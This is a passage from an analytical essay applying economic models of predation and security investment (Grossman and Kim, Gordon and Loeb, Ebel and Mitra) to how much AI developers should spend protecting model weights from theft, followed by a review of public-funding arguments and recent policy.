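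| 2 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 93.3 | 92.9% | 86.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 91.0 | 90.1% | 81.9 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 100% | 80.0 |

In the first three rounds, security and production both decline as the predator grows, as in Grossman and Kim's model. In the fourth round the developer switches, and security jumps to 100% while production drops by 11 units.

The developer can tolerate theft indefinitely if the predator reinvests less than half of what it steals, because the predator's budget then stops growing before it reaches the switching point, whatever the value of θ. If the predator reinvests 30%, for instance, its budget settles at just under 2 units.

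In this example, the developer gained about 22 units by tolerating theft for three rounds, even though the theft enriched the predator. Deterring the predator from the start would have left the developer with 80 units in every round. The developer lost nothing afterwards by waiting, because deterring a rich predator costs no more than deterring a poor one.

That conclusion depends on the predator gaining only wealth from its thefts. If it also learned to attack more effectively, so that θ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 after the third round, deterrence would leave the developer with 66.7 units instead of 80. Within three more rounds, the developer would lose the 22 units it had gained. Stolen weights could plausibly have this effect, since a thief could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to prepare its next break-in. Tolerating early theft would then be much less attractive than in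 the example.

### Many possible predators

*Inequality, Predation and Welfare* makes a different case for tolerating some predation. Grossman and Kim imagine a population in which privileged people have a lot of human capital (skills and education) and unprivileged people have little. People with more human capital can produce more. Anyone can become a predator if that would earn them more than producing. Predators produce nothing and split everything they collectively take equally.

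The privileged decide together how much time producers will devote to guarding, and then everyone chooses whether to produce or steal. The privileged consider two levels of guarding. At the higher level, an unprivileged person gains no more by stealing than by working, so everybody works. At the lower level, there is just enough guarding to keep the privileged from stealing, and all the unprivileged become predators. Grossman and Kim acknowledge that an intermediate level could sometimes be better, and they give a condition that rules this out when the gap between the two groups is not too wide.

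After some rearrangement, their result is that the privileged choose deterrence when

u/(1 − u) ≥ c · (R − 1)

Here u is the unprivileged share of the population, and R is the ratio of what a privileged person can produce to what an unprivileged person can. The number c grows when predators are more effective or guarding is more burdensome.

Suppose c is 0.25 and privileged people produce twice as much as unprivileged people. The privileged then deter predation if at least 20% of the population is unprivileged, and otherwise tolerate it. After theft and the burden of guarding, deterrence leaves a privileged person with the equivalent of 67% of what they produce, whether 10% or 30% of the population is unprivileged. Toleration leaves 73% in the first case and 60% in the second.

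Tolerating theft makes more sense when there are few predators, because they can take only so much between them, while deterring them takes the same amount of guarding however few they are. A society can therefore end up with more theft after it reduces the number of poor people, because the few who remain are no longer worth deterring.

A wide gap in skills favours toleration because people who can produce very little lose very little by giving up work for theft. To deter them, producers must guard so heavily that theft would yield almost nothing. If the privileged produce only 1.5 times as much as the unprivileged, the threshold in the example falls from 20% of the population to 11%.

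Grossman and Kim find that if average human capital is large enough, predators and producers alike consume more in an unequal society that tolerates predation than in an equal one where everybody guards against everybody else. Suppose guarding reduces consumption in the equal society by a fifth, and average human capital is ten times the minimum that people are born with. In the limiting case, each person would then consume 8 units in the equal society and almost 9 in the unequal one. The example shows how much universal guarding can reduce consumption, but it is hard to take seriously as a recommendation, because in that limiting case nearly the whole population would be predators living off a tiny productive elite.

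In both papers, the predator's poverty leads to toleration, but for different reasons. In *Predation and Accumulation*, a poor predator is tolerable because it lacks the resources to do much damage. In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, poor predators are expensive to deter because honest work pays them so little.

These reasons do not always apply together when the target is a set of model weights. A small criminal group may lack the money for a serious attack, in which case a developer can tolerate the remaining risk. A wealthy state with no prospect of training a frontier model itself is hard to deter because it has little to gain from honest effort, and it has enough money to make toleration costly. A rival company that could train a comparable model within a few months should be easier to deter than either, since it has a good alternative to stealing.

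A developer also has to consider the combined strength of weak predators. With θ at 0.25, it should tolerate a single predator that has 2 units to spend. But if three such predators attack at once and their efforts add up, they have 6 units, which is past the switching point, so the developer should deter them.

### Which thieves to stop

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument for limiting the security of AI weights. They recommend that developers protect weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and against insiders who might leak a model for ideological reasons. They do not recommend trying to stop the most capable states, because they think that level of security is implausible.

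The main reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for tolerating some theft is that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme focus and would hobble a country's ability to compete in AI. Much of the damage would come from losing researchers. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would have trouble getting a security clearance. Removing them all would send that talent abroad, and the companies would have to move everyone else to an isolated site.

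Costs like these can move the switching point a long way. Suppose that fortifying beyond 15 units would drive away researchers who account for a tenth of the resources of the developer in the example. Deterrence would then leave it with 72 units instead of 80. Toleration would remain the better policy until the predator could spend nearly 11 units, compared with 5 if no researchers left.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that extreme protection could itself be dangerous. They expect the leading states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give its owner dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that moved its researchers to a remote compound and sealed off its data centres might appear to be preparing such a project, and so provoke an attack. They make a similar point about burying data centres to protect them from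 missiles. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Hackers and disloyal staff would remain a threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues would stop the weaker thieves and tolerate the strongest. Grossman and Kim's growth model does not quite support this position, because the prey in that model tolerates a predator that is weak, and does so because of that weakness. In the developer example, tolerating the strongest thieves could make sense if θ is above 1 for attacks by leading states, or if the hidden costs of deterring them are high enough.

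Hendrycks and colleagues also differ from the economic model on which thefts do the most harm. In the model, a thief does damage in proportion to what it can spend. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about weights becoming public, because nobody could then take them back and because terrorists are far more likely than a rival superpower to use AI to make biological weapons. A thief with almost no money could make weights public by posting a single file. If they are right, a developer cannot decide which thieves to tolerate by comparing their budgets. They are prepared to tolerate a theft that gives a rival state a capable AI model. They suggest that superpowers compete in areas such as chip production and drone manufacturing instead of each trying to be the only one with advanced AI.

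Most of the measures they propose for companies are cheap, such as multi-factor authentication, automatic screen locks and limiting access to the weights to people who need it. A less familiar one is to announce, truthfully or not, that the weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief could not safely rely on them. In the model, this would make the loot worth less to the predator, which reduces both its reason to attack and the wall needed to deter it.

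Some developers already aim for roughly this level of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, while others have made no public security commitments. In the model, tolerating some theft still requires substantial spending on security. Against a predator that can spend 2 units, the developer does best by spending 6.6, more than three times as much. If it spent only 1 unit, it would keep 66 units of output instead of 86.8.

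### When the thief is a state

One objection to toleration is that the most dangerous thieves of weights are not weak. When θ is 0.25, a developer should switch to deterrence once a predator can spend 5% as much as the developer's total resources. For a developer with $5 billion a year, that is $250 million. The SL5 Task Force plans for an attacker with up to $1 billion, and a developer would need $20 billion to bring such an attacker down to the switching point. A large developer could treat most attackers near the bottom of RAND's scale as weak, but could hardly do the same for those at the top.

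This comparison is rough. The Task Force's attacker may spread its money over several years, while the developer's resources are annual. A state also has other targets and may not want to spend its full budget on one company. But it can reuse its tools, so its spending on a single attack understates its strength. The comparison also assumes that defence has the advantage. If θ is above 1 for state attacks, a budget beyond the switching point is no longer enough to justify deterrence, and a position closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues may be right.

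A second problem is that developers cannot switch policies quickly. In Grossman and Kim's model, the generation that decides to deter the predator can build the necessary fortifications at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues, as Aschenbrenner does, for starting early because security against the most capable states could take many years. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that it would take years but treat this as a reason not to try.

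If strong defences take that long to build, a developer that tolerates theft today has to start paying for deterrence well before the predator reaches the switching point. Otherwise its defences may be too weak when the predator's budget grows. Suppose the developer has spent 6.6 units on fortification because the predator could spend only 2, and the predator's budget then jumps to 20 because a government has decided that the weights matter. The developer would keep only 53 units until it could build more, compared with 80 if the stronger defences had been ready. In the table of rounds above, the predator reaches the switching point between the third and fourth rounds, so a developer that needs two rounds to build its defences must start in the second, when tolerating theft still looks clearly better.

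Finally, the model treats theft as a steady loss. If we instead read the share lost as a probability, a developer facing a predator with 2 units has about a 7% chance of losing its weights in any one year, and about a 52% chance of at least one theft over ten years if nothing else changes. A producer of ordinary goods can tolerate an average loss of 7% a year, because each year's output replaces what it lost the year before.

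A developer may not be able to replace what it loses in the same way. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary could redistribute an unrestricted version of a stolen model at scale, and that such thefts could intensify the race between countries. A company that trains a much better model every year might still accept the 7%, because a thief would get only a model that was about to become outdated. A company whose current model could do most of the work of building its successors would lose far more from a single theft and have much less reason to accept the risk as routine.

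## The case for setting the budget by expected loss

A developer that accepts some risk of theft still has to decide how much of that risk to remove. Economists who study information security usually treat this as an ordinary investment decision. They estimate how much each extra dollar of security would reduce the expected loss, and recommend spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. They take the threat as given, whereas in the models of deterrence and toleration the predator's choices determined the budget.

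### Gordon and Loeb's model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gave this approach its standard form. It models a company that protects one set of information over a single period. In *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, Farrow (2016) interprets "information" broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property, so model weights would qualify.

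The potential loss, L, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company adds no security, which makes vL the expected loss before any new spending. The company invests z dollars, and the probability that an attempt succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers this probability by less than the one before, and that no finite amount brings it to zero. The net benefit of the investment is

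[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

and it is greatest when

−S_z(z, v) · L = 1

where S_z is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar. The left side is the expected loss that the last dollar prevents, and the right side is the dollar.

To get further, Gordon and Loeb worked with two classes of breach function:

- Class I: S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1
- Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

In both classes, α measures how productive security spending is. Gordon and Loeb proved that for either class and any values of α and β, the best investment never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

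Suppose that a theft of weights would cost a developer $4 billion, that one serious attempt is certain, and that the attempt would succeed half the time. The expected loss is $2 billion. Let the breach function be the simplest in class I, S = v/(αz + 1), with α at 2 per billion dollars, so that the first half billion dollars of spending halves the risk. The first dollar prevents $4 of expected loss, and the return falls to exactly $1 when

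2 · 2/(2z + 1)² = 1

which gives z = 0.5. The developer should therefore invest $0.5 billion and live with a remaining expected loss of $1 billion. The ceiling is about $0.74 billion. These figures are invented, as are the others in the examples below.

The investment in this example is 25% of the expected loss, the highest share that is ever optimal under this breach function. With the same α and an expected loss of $20 billion, the best investment is $2.7 billion, or 13%. With an expected loss of $0.5 billion or less, the developer should add nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent at most a dollar of loss.

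In Class II, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company may do best to add no protection. With the same L and α as before, a developer whose vulnerability is 50% should invest almost exactly the ceiling of $0.74 billion, but one whose vulnerability is 90% should add nothing. If leading states would nearly always succeed in stealing the weights, this version of the model supports the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues not to try to stop them.

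Gordon and Loeb's simplest breach function is also the contest formula rewritten. If the predator's attack effort g is fixed, the developer loses a share θg/(h + θg), which equals 1/(αh + 1) with α = 1/(θg). For the developer with 100 units who faces a fixed attack of 10, their rule gives about 13.3 units of security. The earlier calculation gave 13.5, slightly more because output the developer gives up for security can no longer be stolen.

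### Why 37% is not a general ceiling

Some writers treat the 37% figure as a limit on security budgets in general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to companies' controls on AI agents, and concludes that a programme costing more than about a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) disagrees, arguing that diminishing returns alone do not imply any universal fraction.

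The mathematics supports the second view. Suppose each extra dollar removes a constant percentage, c, of the remaining risk, as in class II. The best investment as a share of expected loss is then ln(x)/x, where x is c times the expected loss, and this share peaks at 1/e. If the percentage falls as spending rises, as in class I, the peak is lower. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the 1/e ceiling holds for every log-convex breach function, meaning one in which the percentage never rises with spending.

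Security measures need not work that way. According to *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006), Kjell Hausken gave the first counterexamples in 2006. He dropped the assumption that returns diminish from the start. In one of his cases, the first dollars achieve little, later ones achieve more, and only then do returns decline. A company in that position must either spend enough to get past the unproductive stretch or spend nothing, and its best budget can exceed 37% of the expected loss.

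Willemson wanted a counterexample that kept Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions. He started with a function in which a finite sum, b, removes the risk completely:

S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero from there on

Each extra dollar still removes less risk than the last, but it removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk as spending approaches b. With k just above 2, the best investment can come close to 50% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb do not allow the risk to reach zero, so Willemson replaced the end of the curve with a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. This left the best investment unchanged. He then dropped the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which let k fall towards 1 and the best investment approach 100% of the expected loss. For an expected loss of $2 billion, a developer could rightly spend nearly $1 billion if k is just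 above 2, and about $1.6 billion if k is 1.1 and b is about $1.7 billion.

Gordon, Loeb and a co-author later acknowledged in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the 37% rule does not always hold, citing Willemson and Hausken. Willemson thought the model deserved further study but saw no reason to think that either of the original classes described any real system.

Fixed costs can also push the best budget above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security and can add to it in small steps. If the developer in the example had to spend $0.3 billion on a building before any other spending could take effect, its best total budget would be $0.8 billion, or 40% of expected loss. It would still be $0.2 billion better off than if it spent nothing. Much of what RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend for the highest security levels is a fixed cost like this, because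 a shielded building gives no protection until it is complete.

### When the attacker responds

Gordon and Loeb explicitly leave out how attackers change strategy in response to new security. In *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, Hausken (2006) instead modeled firms competing with hackers over the firms' assets, with each firm's investment depending on the average level of attack.

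Ebel and Mitra kept Gordon and Loeb's breach functions and added an attacker who moves second. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (2023), a later version of their paper, specifies that the attacker knows the breach probability after the defender's improvements. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a single success brings a gain of G. Attacking stops being worthwhile when s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is roughly c/G when c is small relative to G. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower s to that level the price of deterrence.

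The next table applies their model to the $4 billion theft, with v at 50% and α at 2 per billion as before. The thief would gain $1 billion from the theft and spend $100 million on each attempt. A fraction of an attempt represents a smaller effort.

| Developer's investment ($ billion) | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of theft | Investment plus expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
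| 0 | 50% | 2.8 | 86% | 3.42 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.7 | 65% | 3.11 |
| 1.0 | 17% | 3.3 | 45% | 2.81 |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 25% | 2.50 |
| 2.0 | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 2.20 |
| 2.13 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 2.13 |

The developer does best by spending the full $2.13 billion needed for deterrence. That is more than four times the budget under Gordon and Loeb's rule, and more than the $2 billion expected loss on which the rule is based. The rule's budget is too low because it assumes only one attempt. A thief who stands to gain $1 billion will try several times, and will at first try harder as the defences improve, because each attempt is less likely to work. Ebel and Mitra compare this phase to an arms race, and found that the attacker's effort peaks at 1/e of what the prize could justify, or about $370 million of attempts in this example.

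Taking the attacker into account does not always raise the budget. Ebel and Mitra found that the defender's best choice is always "all in", "some" or "none", and that a small change in circumstances can switch it from one to another. In the example, if an attempt costs $65 million, the developer should spend about $3.5 billion, or 87% of what a theft would cost it. If an attempt costs $60 million, deterrence would take $3.8 billion, and the developer is better off spending nothing.

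That jump makes little difference to the developer's total cost, which is around $3.5 billion on one side and $3.7 billion on the other. But the probability of theft is zero in the first case and 91% in the second, so anyone else whom the theft would hurt has much more at stake in the choice than the developer.

The jumps depend on the form of the model. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks on AI systems in which attacker and defender race to find the same flaw. The defender can pay to find flaws sooner or to repair the damage faster after a break-in. When repair speed is held fixed, the best investment changes smoothly with the cost of finding flaws. The defender adds nothing when that cost is high, buys partial protection when it is intermediate, and deters the attacker completely when it is low.

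Suppose again that a break-in would cost $4 billion, that existing defences leave a 50% chance of one, and that full deterrence requires the developer to find flaws four times as fast as it does now. The developer would then have to add three times its present speed. If each of those three additions costs $0.5 billion, it should buy full deterrence for $1.5 billion, or 75% of its $2 billion expected loss. At $0.7 billion each, full deterrence would cost $2.1 billion, more than the expected loss it prevents. The developer should then spend about $0.73 billion and accept a 29% chance of a break-in. At $1 billion or more each, it should add nothing.

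This model suits break-ins whose damage ends when the defender repairs the flaw. Repairing a flaw doesn't recover stolen weights, so a developer guarding weights can use only the half of this model about finding flaws before attackers do.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) also concludes that the best investment is higher when the attacker responds. Its contest model reduces to Gordon and Loeb's when the attacker does not react. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the increase holds only while deterrence remains affordable. The expected-loss budget is therefore not a safe minimum or maximum for a developer when a capable attacker is watching.

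### A fraction of what?

The 37% ceiling is a fraction of the expected loss, while the deterrence share, θ/(1 + θ), is a fraction of everything the developer has, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. The table compares the resulting budgets for a developer with $5 billion a year, using the same simple breach function with α at 2 per billion. With θ at 0.25, the deterrence share is 20%, or $1 billion, in every row.

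| Expected loss ($ billion) | Best investment under the expected-loss rule ($ billion) | As a share of resources | 37% ceiling as a share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 4% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10% | 15% |
| 8 | 1.50 | 30% | 59% |
| 20 | 2.66 | 53% | 147% |

The two rules give the same budget when the expected loss is $4.5 billion. The expected-loss rule gives a smaller budget below that figure and a larger one above it. The loss can exceed a year's resources because Gordon and Loeb count future profits, whereas the deterrence example includes only one period's output.

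The expected-loss rule is the better guide when attackers' efforts do not depend on what the developer does and the developer can reasonably estimate the damage. Untargeted attacks fit this description well, as do many ordinary thefts of customer data, for which companies have long records of attempts and costs. The deterrence share suits a developer facing a capable attacker that studies the target first and has other uses for its money, provided that defence has the advantage. It requires estimates of θ and of how much the thief wants the weights, but not of L.

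Neither rule handles a state with a fixed espionage budget well. Such a state will not be deterred, so it is reasonable to take the threat as given. But Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude national assets and potentially catastrophic losses from their model, because they assume a company that cares only about average outcomes. They add that a risk-averse company should invest more, but they don't say how much.

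### What would a theft cost?

For model weights, the weakest part of the expected-loss rule is the estimate of the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft on record, so a developer cannot estimate v or L from past cases.

Estimates made from first principles vary widely. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 and further progress comes from using more computing power each time a model runs. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training such a model, which has been falling about fourfold a year, and the thief would still pay a lot to run it. At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would shrink to about $5 million in two years. The developer's loss can differ greatly from the thief's gain, but if it were anywhere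 near $5 million, the rule in the example would justify no extra security.

At the other extreme, *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could imperil developers' entire businesses. If a company stood to lose $40 billion this way and v were still 50%, its expected loss would be $20 billion and its best investment would be $2.7 billion.

Smaller errors in estimating the expected loss, L, have a fairly modest effect on the budget. In the simple breach function, the best budget grows roughly with the square root of L once L is large, so a developer that overestimates L by a factor of four will spend only about twice as much as it should. Gordon and Loeb suggest that overestimates are likely, because security vendors like to quote potential losses, which are typically about ten times the expected ones. The productivity of spending, α, is just as uncertain, and its effect on the budget is less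 obvious. With an expected loss of $2 billion, the best investment is zero if α is 0.5 per billion dollars, $0.5 billion if it is 2, and only $0.18 billion if it is 50, because when spending is that productive, a small amount removes most of the expected loss.

A developer that cannot estimate L can instead start from a proposed budget and work out how large L must be to justify it. In the example, a security budget of $1 billion is worthwhile only if the expected loss without it is at least $4.5 billion. With a vulnerability of 50%, a theft would have to cost the company at least $9 billion. A developer whose model will be out of date in six months would find it hard to defend that figure, while one whose model is about to take over much of its research might consider it low.

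## The case for public money and shared defence

A developer that budgets by expected loss counts only its own losses, and one that spends to deter theft stops once its own weights are safe. Neither has a reason to consider how its security affects other developers or the public. Supporters of public funding conclude that developers left to themselves will spend the wrong amount, and that governments should pay for security, require it or provide it.

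### Guarding alone and guarding together

*Producers and Predators* (Grossman, 1998) compares individual and collective guarding in a model where, as in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, people choose whether to produce or steal. Grossman found that the ratio of predators to producers and society's losses from predation depend fundamentally on whether people make guarding decisions individually or collectively.

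Grossman (2002), in *Make us a king*, works through a simple version in which everyone starts with the same resources. Let R be the number of predators per producer, and let G be what a producer spends on guarding for each unit it puts into production. A producer then keeps the share

p = 1/(1 + θR/G)

of its output, which is the earlier contest formula with predators in place of attack effort. Predators again share their takings equally, so a predator's income is θ/G times a producer's. Theft therefore pays better than work when G is below θ and worse when G is above it.

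A producer who decides alone takes the number of predators as given, and its best choice of G is √(θR). When there are few predators, G falls below θ and more people turn to theft, but when there are many, G rises above θ and some predators go back to work. The population settles where R and G both equal θ. If θ is 0.25, a fifth of the population are predators and each producer spends a fifth of its resources on guarding. Output per person is then 64% of what it would be if nobody stole or guarded.

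If the producers instead decide together and set G just above θ, everyone earns more from work than from theft, so nobody steals. Each producer spends barely more on guarding than before, but output per person rises to 80% of its potential because the former predators are now working.

| θ | Predators when producers decide alone | Output per person, deciding alone | Output per person, deciding together |
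|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 82.6% | 90.9% |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

A single producer has no reason to add that last bit of guarding. If one of 1,000 producers builds a higher wall, it pays the whole cost but lowers the average predator's income by only about a thousandth. The other 999 get nearly all the benefit of any fall in the number of predators. Grossman calls deterrence a non-excludable public good, meaning that producers cannot keep its benefits from people who did not pay for it.

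He adds that when some people have far fewer resources than others, a state would still choose more guarding than individuals would, but it might not choose enough to deter all of the poor.

Whether producers guard individually or collectively can also affect their support for improving potential predators' other opportunities. Grossman and Kim (1998) argue in *Human Capital and Predation* that well-off producers who guard individually prefer an elitist education policy, which reduces the number of poor people but does not improve the skills of those who remain poor. Under collective guarding, these producers have more reason to support education that makes deterrence cheaper.

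This problem is smaller in the AI industry than in Grossman's society because there are only a handful of frontier developers. In the earlier example with one developer and one predator, the developer took full account of how the predator would respond, so a collective decision could not have improved on its choice. If five equal developers face the same thieves, each gets about a fifth of the benefit from making weight theft a less attractive occupation, so each will underspend somewhat. But the case for public money depends more on people outside the industry.

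### Harm to outsiders and attacks on the neighbours

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision. Security spending creates at least two externalities, and they have opposite effects.

The first is the harm that a breach does to others. Bono reports that Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added this harm to their model in 2015 and found that companies invest less than would be best for society. In the earlier example, a theft would cost the developer $4 billion, and its best choice was to spend $0.5 billion and accept a 25% chance of theft. If the theft would also cost other people $12 billion, applying the same rule to the total loss of $16 billion gives a budget of $1.5 billion, which halves the chance of theft.

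The second externality arises when a stronger defence sends the attacker to somebody else. Grossman mentions in a footnote that if your neighbours build high walls and you don't, your house becomes the easier target. That gives each producer a reason to spend more on guarding, however many predators there are.

A variation on the developer example shows how much this can waste. Suppose two developers have 100 units each, θ is 0.25, and a predator has 2 units to spend. The predator can attack only one developer and picks the one with less fortification. If the developers could agree to fortify equally, and each was equally likely to be attacked, they would do best to spend about 4.5 units each, and each would keep 90.7 units on average.

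But either could escape the attack by spending slightly more than the other. They would outbid each other until, at about 13 units, the one that was behind would do better to drop back to 6.6 units and accept the attack. The other could then cut its own spending to just above 6.6, and the race would start again. In equilibrium, each developer varies its spending unpredictably between 6.6 and about 13 units and keeps 86.8 units on average. A developer that is the predator's only target keeps the same amount, so the race cancels everything the two could have gained from sharing the risk.

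Which externality matters more depends on the thief. A criminal group looking for any frontier model will move on to the weakest developer. A state that wants one particular company's weights has less reason to switch targets, so that company's security spending does little harm to its competitors. Theft harms outsiders in both cases.

### Too many walls and too few warnings

Bono combines the two ideas and argues that companies overspend on their own defences and underspend on shared information about threats. The formal argument covers a single organisation with many "attack surfaces", or places an attacker might get in. Suppose its analysts divide their attention among ten surfaces. If nothing they learn about one surface helps with another, the attacker's extra effort, relative to the defender's, is ten times as effective as it would be with one surface. That factor drops to about 1.8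 if every clue is half as useful on the other surfaces as on the one where it was found, and to one if every clue is fully useful everywhere.

Bono then extends this reasoning to many organisations. An attacker chooses the target with the best combination of value and vulnerability, so each company's defences protect it partly by diverting attacks to others. Sharing threat intelligence, by contrast, helps other companies, because analysts can detect some campaigns only with evidence from many companies. But a company that contributes its evidence gets only a small part of the benefit. A planner acting for society would therefore move money from private defences to shared detection.

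Bono presents this double failure as a conjecture and does not derive it from a model with several defenders. The first half follows the logic of a 2016 paper by Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar on security in networks, and the second relies on standard reasoning about public goods.

Bono also identifies limits to shared detection. It cannot stop an initial break-in through a compromised supplier, though it can help a defender notice what the intruder does next. A state pursuing a very valuable target would probably switch to simpler attacks rather than give up. But a thief who has broken in still has to find terabytes of weights and get them out, so a warning after the break-in can be useful. AI developers also have a commercial reason not to report attempted thefts, since a report may reveal a weakness to competitors and customers.

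### Why AI companies might fall short

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) gives two reasons why market forces will not produce enough security for AI systems. First, companies bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted hidden backdoors in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Second, there is a race to the bottom, in which a company that invests heavily in security loses ground to competitors that do not.

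The two problems call for different remedies. Even a company with no competitors would ignore harm to outsiders, so that problem needs money or a legal duty. The race would end if all the companies raised their security together, which in principle requires no public money.

As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' published commitments at the time. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI promised no specific security measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. These commitments are consistent with both explanations, and also with the simpler explanation that the companies thought theft was unlikely.

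Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a company's view of the race. Earlier versions of this voluntary policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company expects to do regardless of others from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

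Anthropic puts the strongest security measures among its recommendations. It thinks every frontier developer would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Its own plan for such models includes maintaining or improving its existing protections, known as ASL-3, and pursuing ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched these projects. In May 2025 it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

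Anthropic has also promised to follow the industry recommendations once it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A promise like this removes the fear of falling behind, but if every company waits for the others, none will act. Companies would also need a way to check one another's security measures, which they have good reasons to keep secret. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

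Such a regime could make security cheaper as well as more common. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers that accept credible oversight would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, which in the economic models amounts to removing some of the predators. Each developer would need to guard only against the strongest attackers outside the regime.

A company has an obvious interest in saying that acting alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. Neither Nevo nor Anthropic estimates how far a developer would fall behind its competitors by moving to SL4 first, so it is hard to tell whether this is a real obstacle or an excuse.

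### A national programme

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year programme, in which the White House would coordinate the defence, commerce, energy and intelligence agencies. It would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and security operations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools to replace insecure software and to prove mathematically that code behaves as intended. The government would help manufacturers build protection against tampering into standard chips. Federal agencies would design a vetting process for staff with access to sensitive systems. This vetting might require exceptions to employment law like those for nuclear plants.

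Every three months, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats and speed up security clearances for key staff so that those staff could receive the warnings.

The public-good argument supports some of this much better than the rest. Once somebody has paid for a verification tool or a warning about a new attack, every developer can use it at little extra cost. If a tool cost $300 million and saved each of five developers $100 million, none of them would buy it alone, although together they would come out $200 million ahead. Nevo thinks commercial testers cannot replicate the methods used in the test attacks, so a company could not buy such attacks from them.

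Secure data centres are different, because one company's use of the chips leaves fewer for the others. Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and then build full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The case for publicly funding these facilities has to rest on the harm a theft would do to outsiders.

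Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants to have the tools ready without settling when anyone will use them. He argues that having them ready does not by itself slow AI progress, and that the government could later require companies to adopt them, offer incentives or let the companies choose.

### What governments have done so far

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It calls for extensive cybersecurity measures (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

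The word "adequate" is open to interpretation, since security that is adequate for a company's shareholders may be far from adequate for everyone a theft could harm. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act leaves a great deal to providers' discretion, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that enforcement needs. They were writing about AI agents, but both criticisms seem to apply to securing model weights too.

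The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), California requires developers of large frontier models to publish their risk frameworks and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size would hardly affect a security budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, and requiring developers to publish a framework is weaker than requiring them to meet a standard.

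Federal policy has so far relied on cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), on 2 June 2026. The order begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

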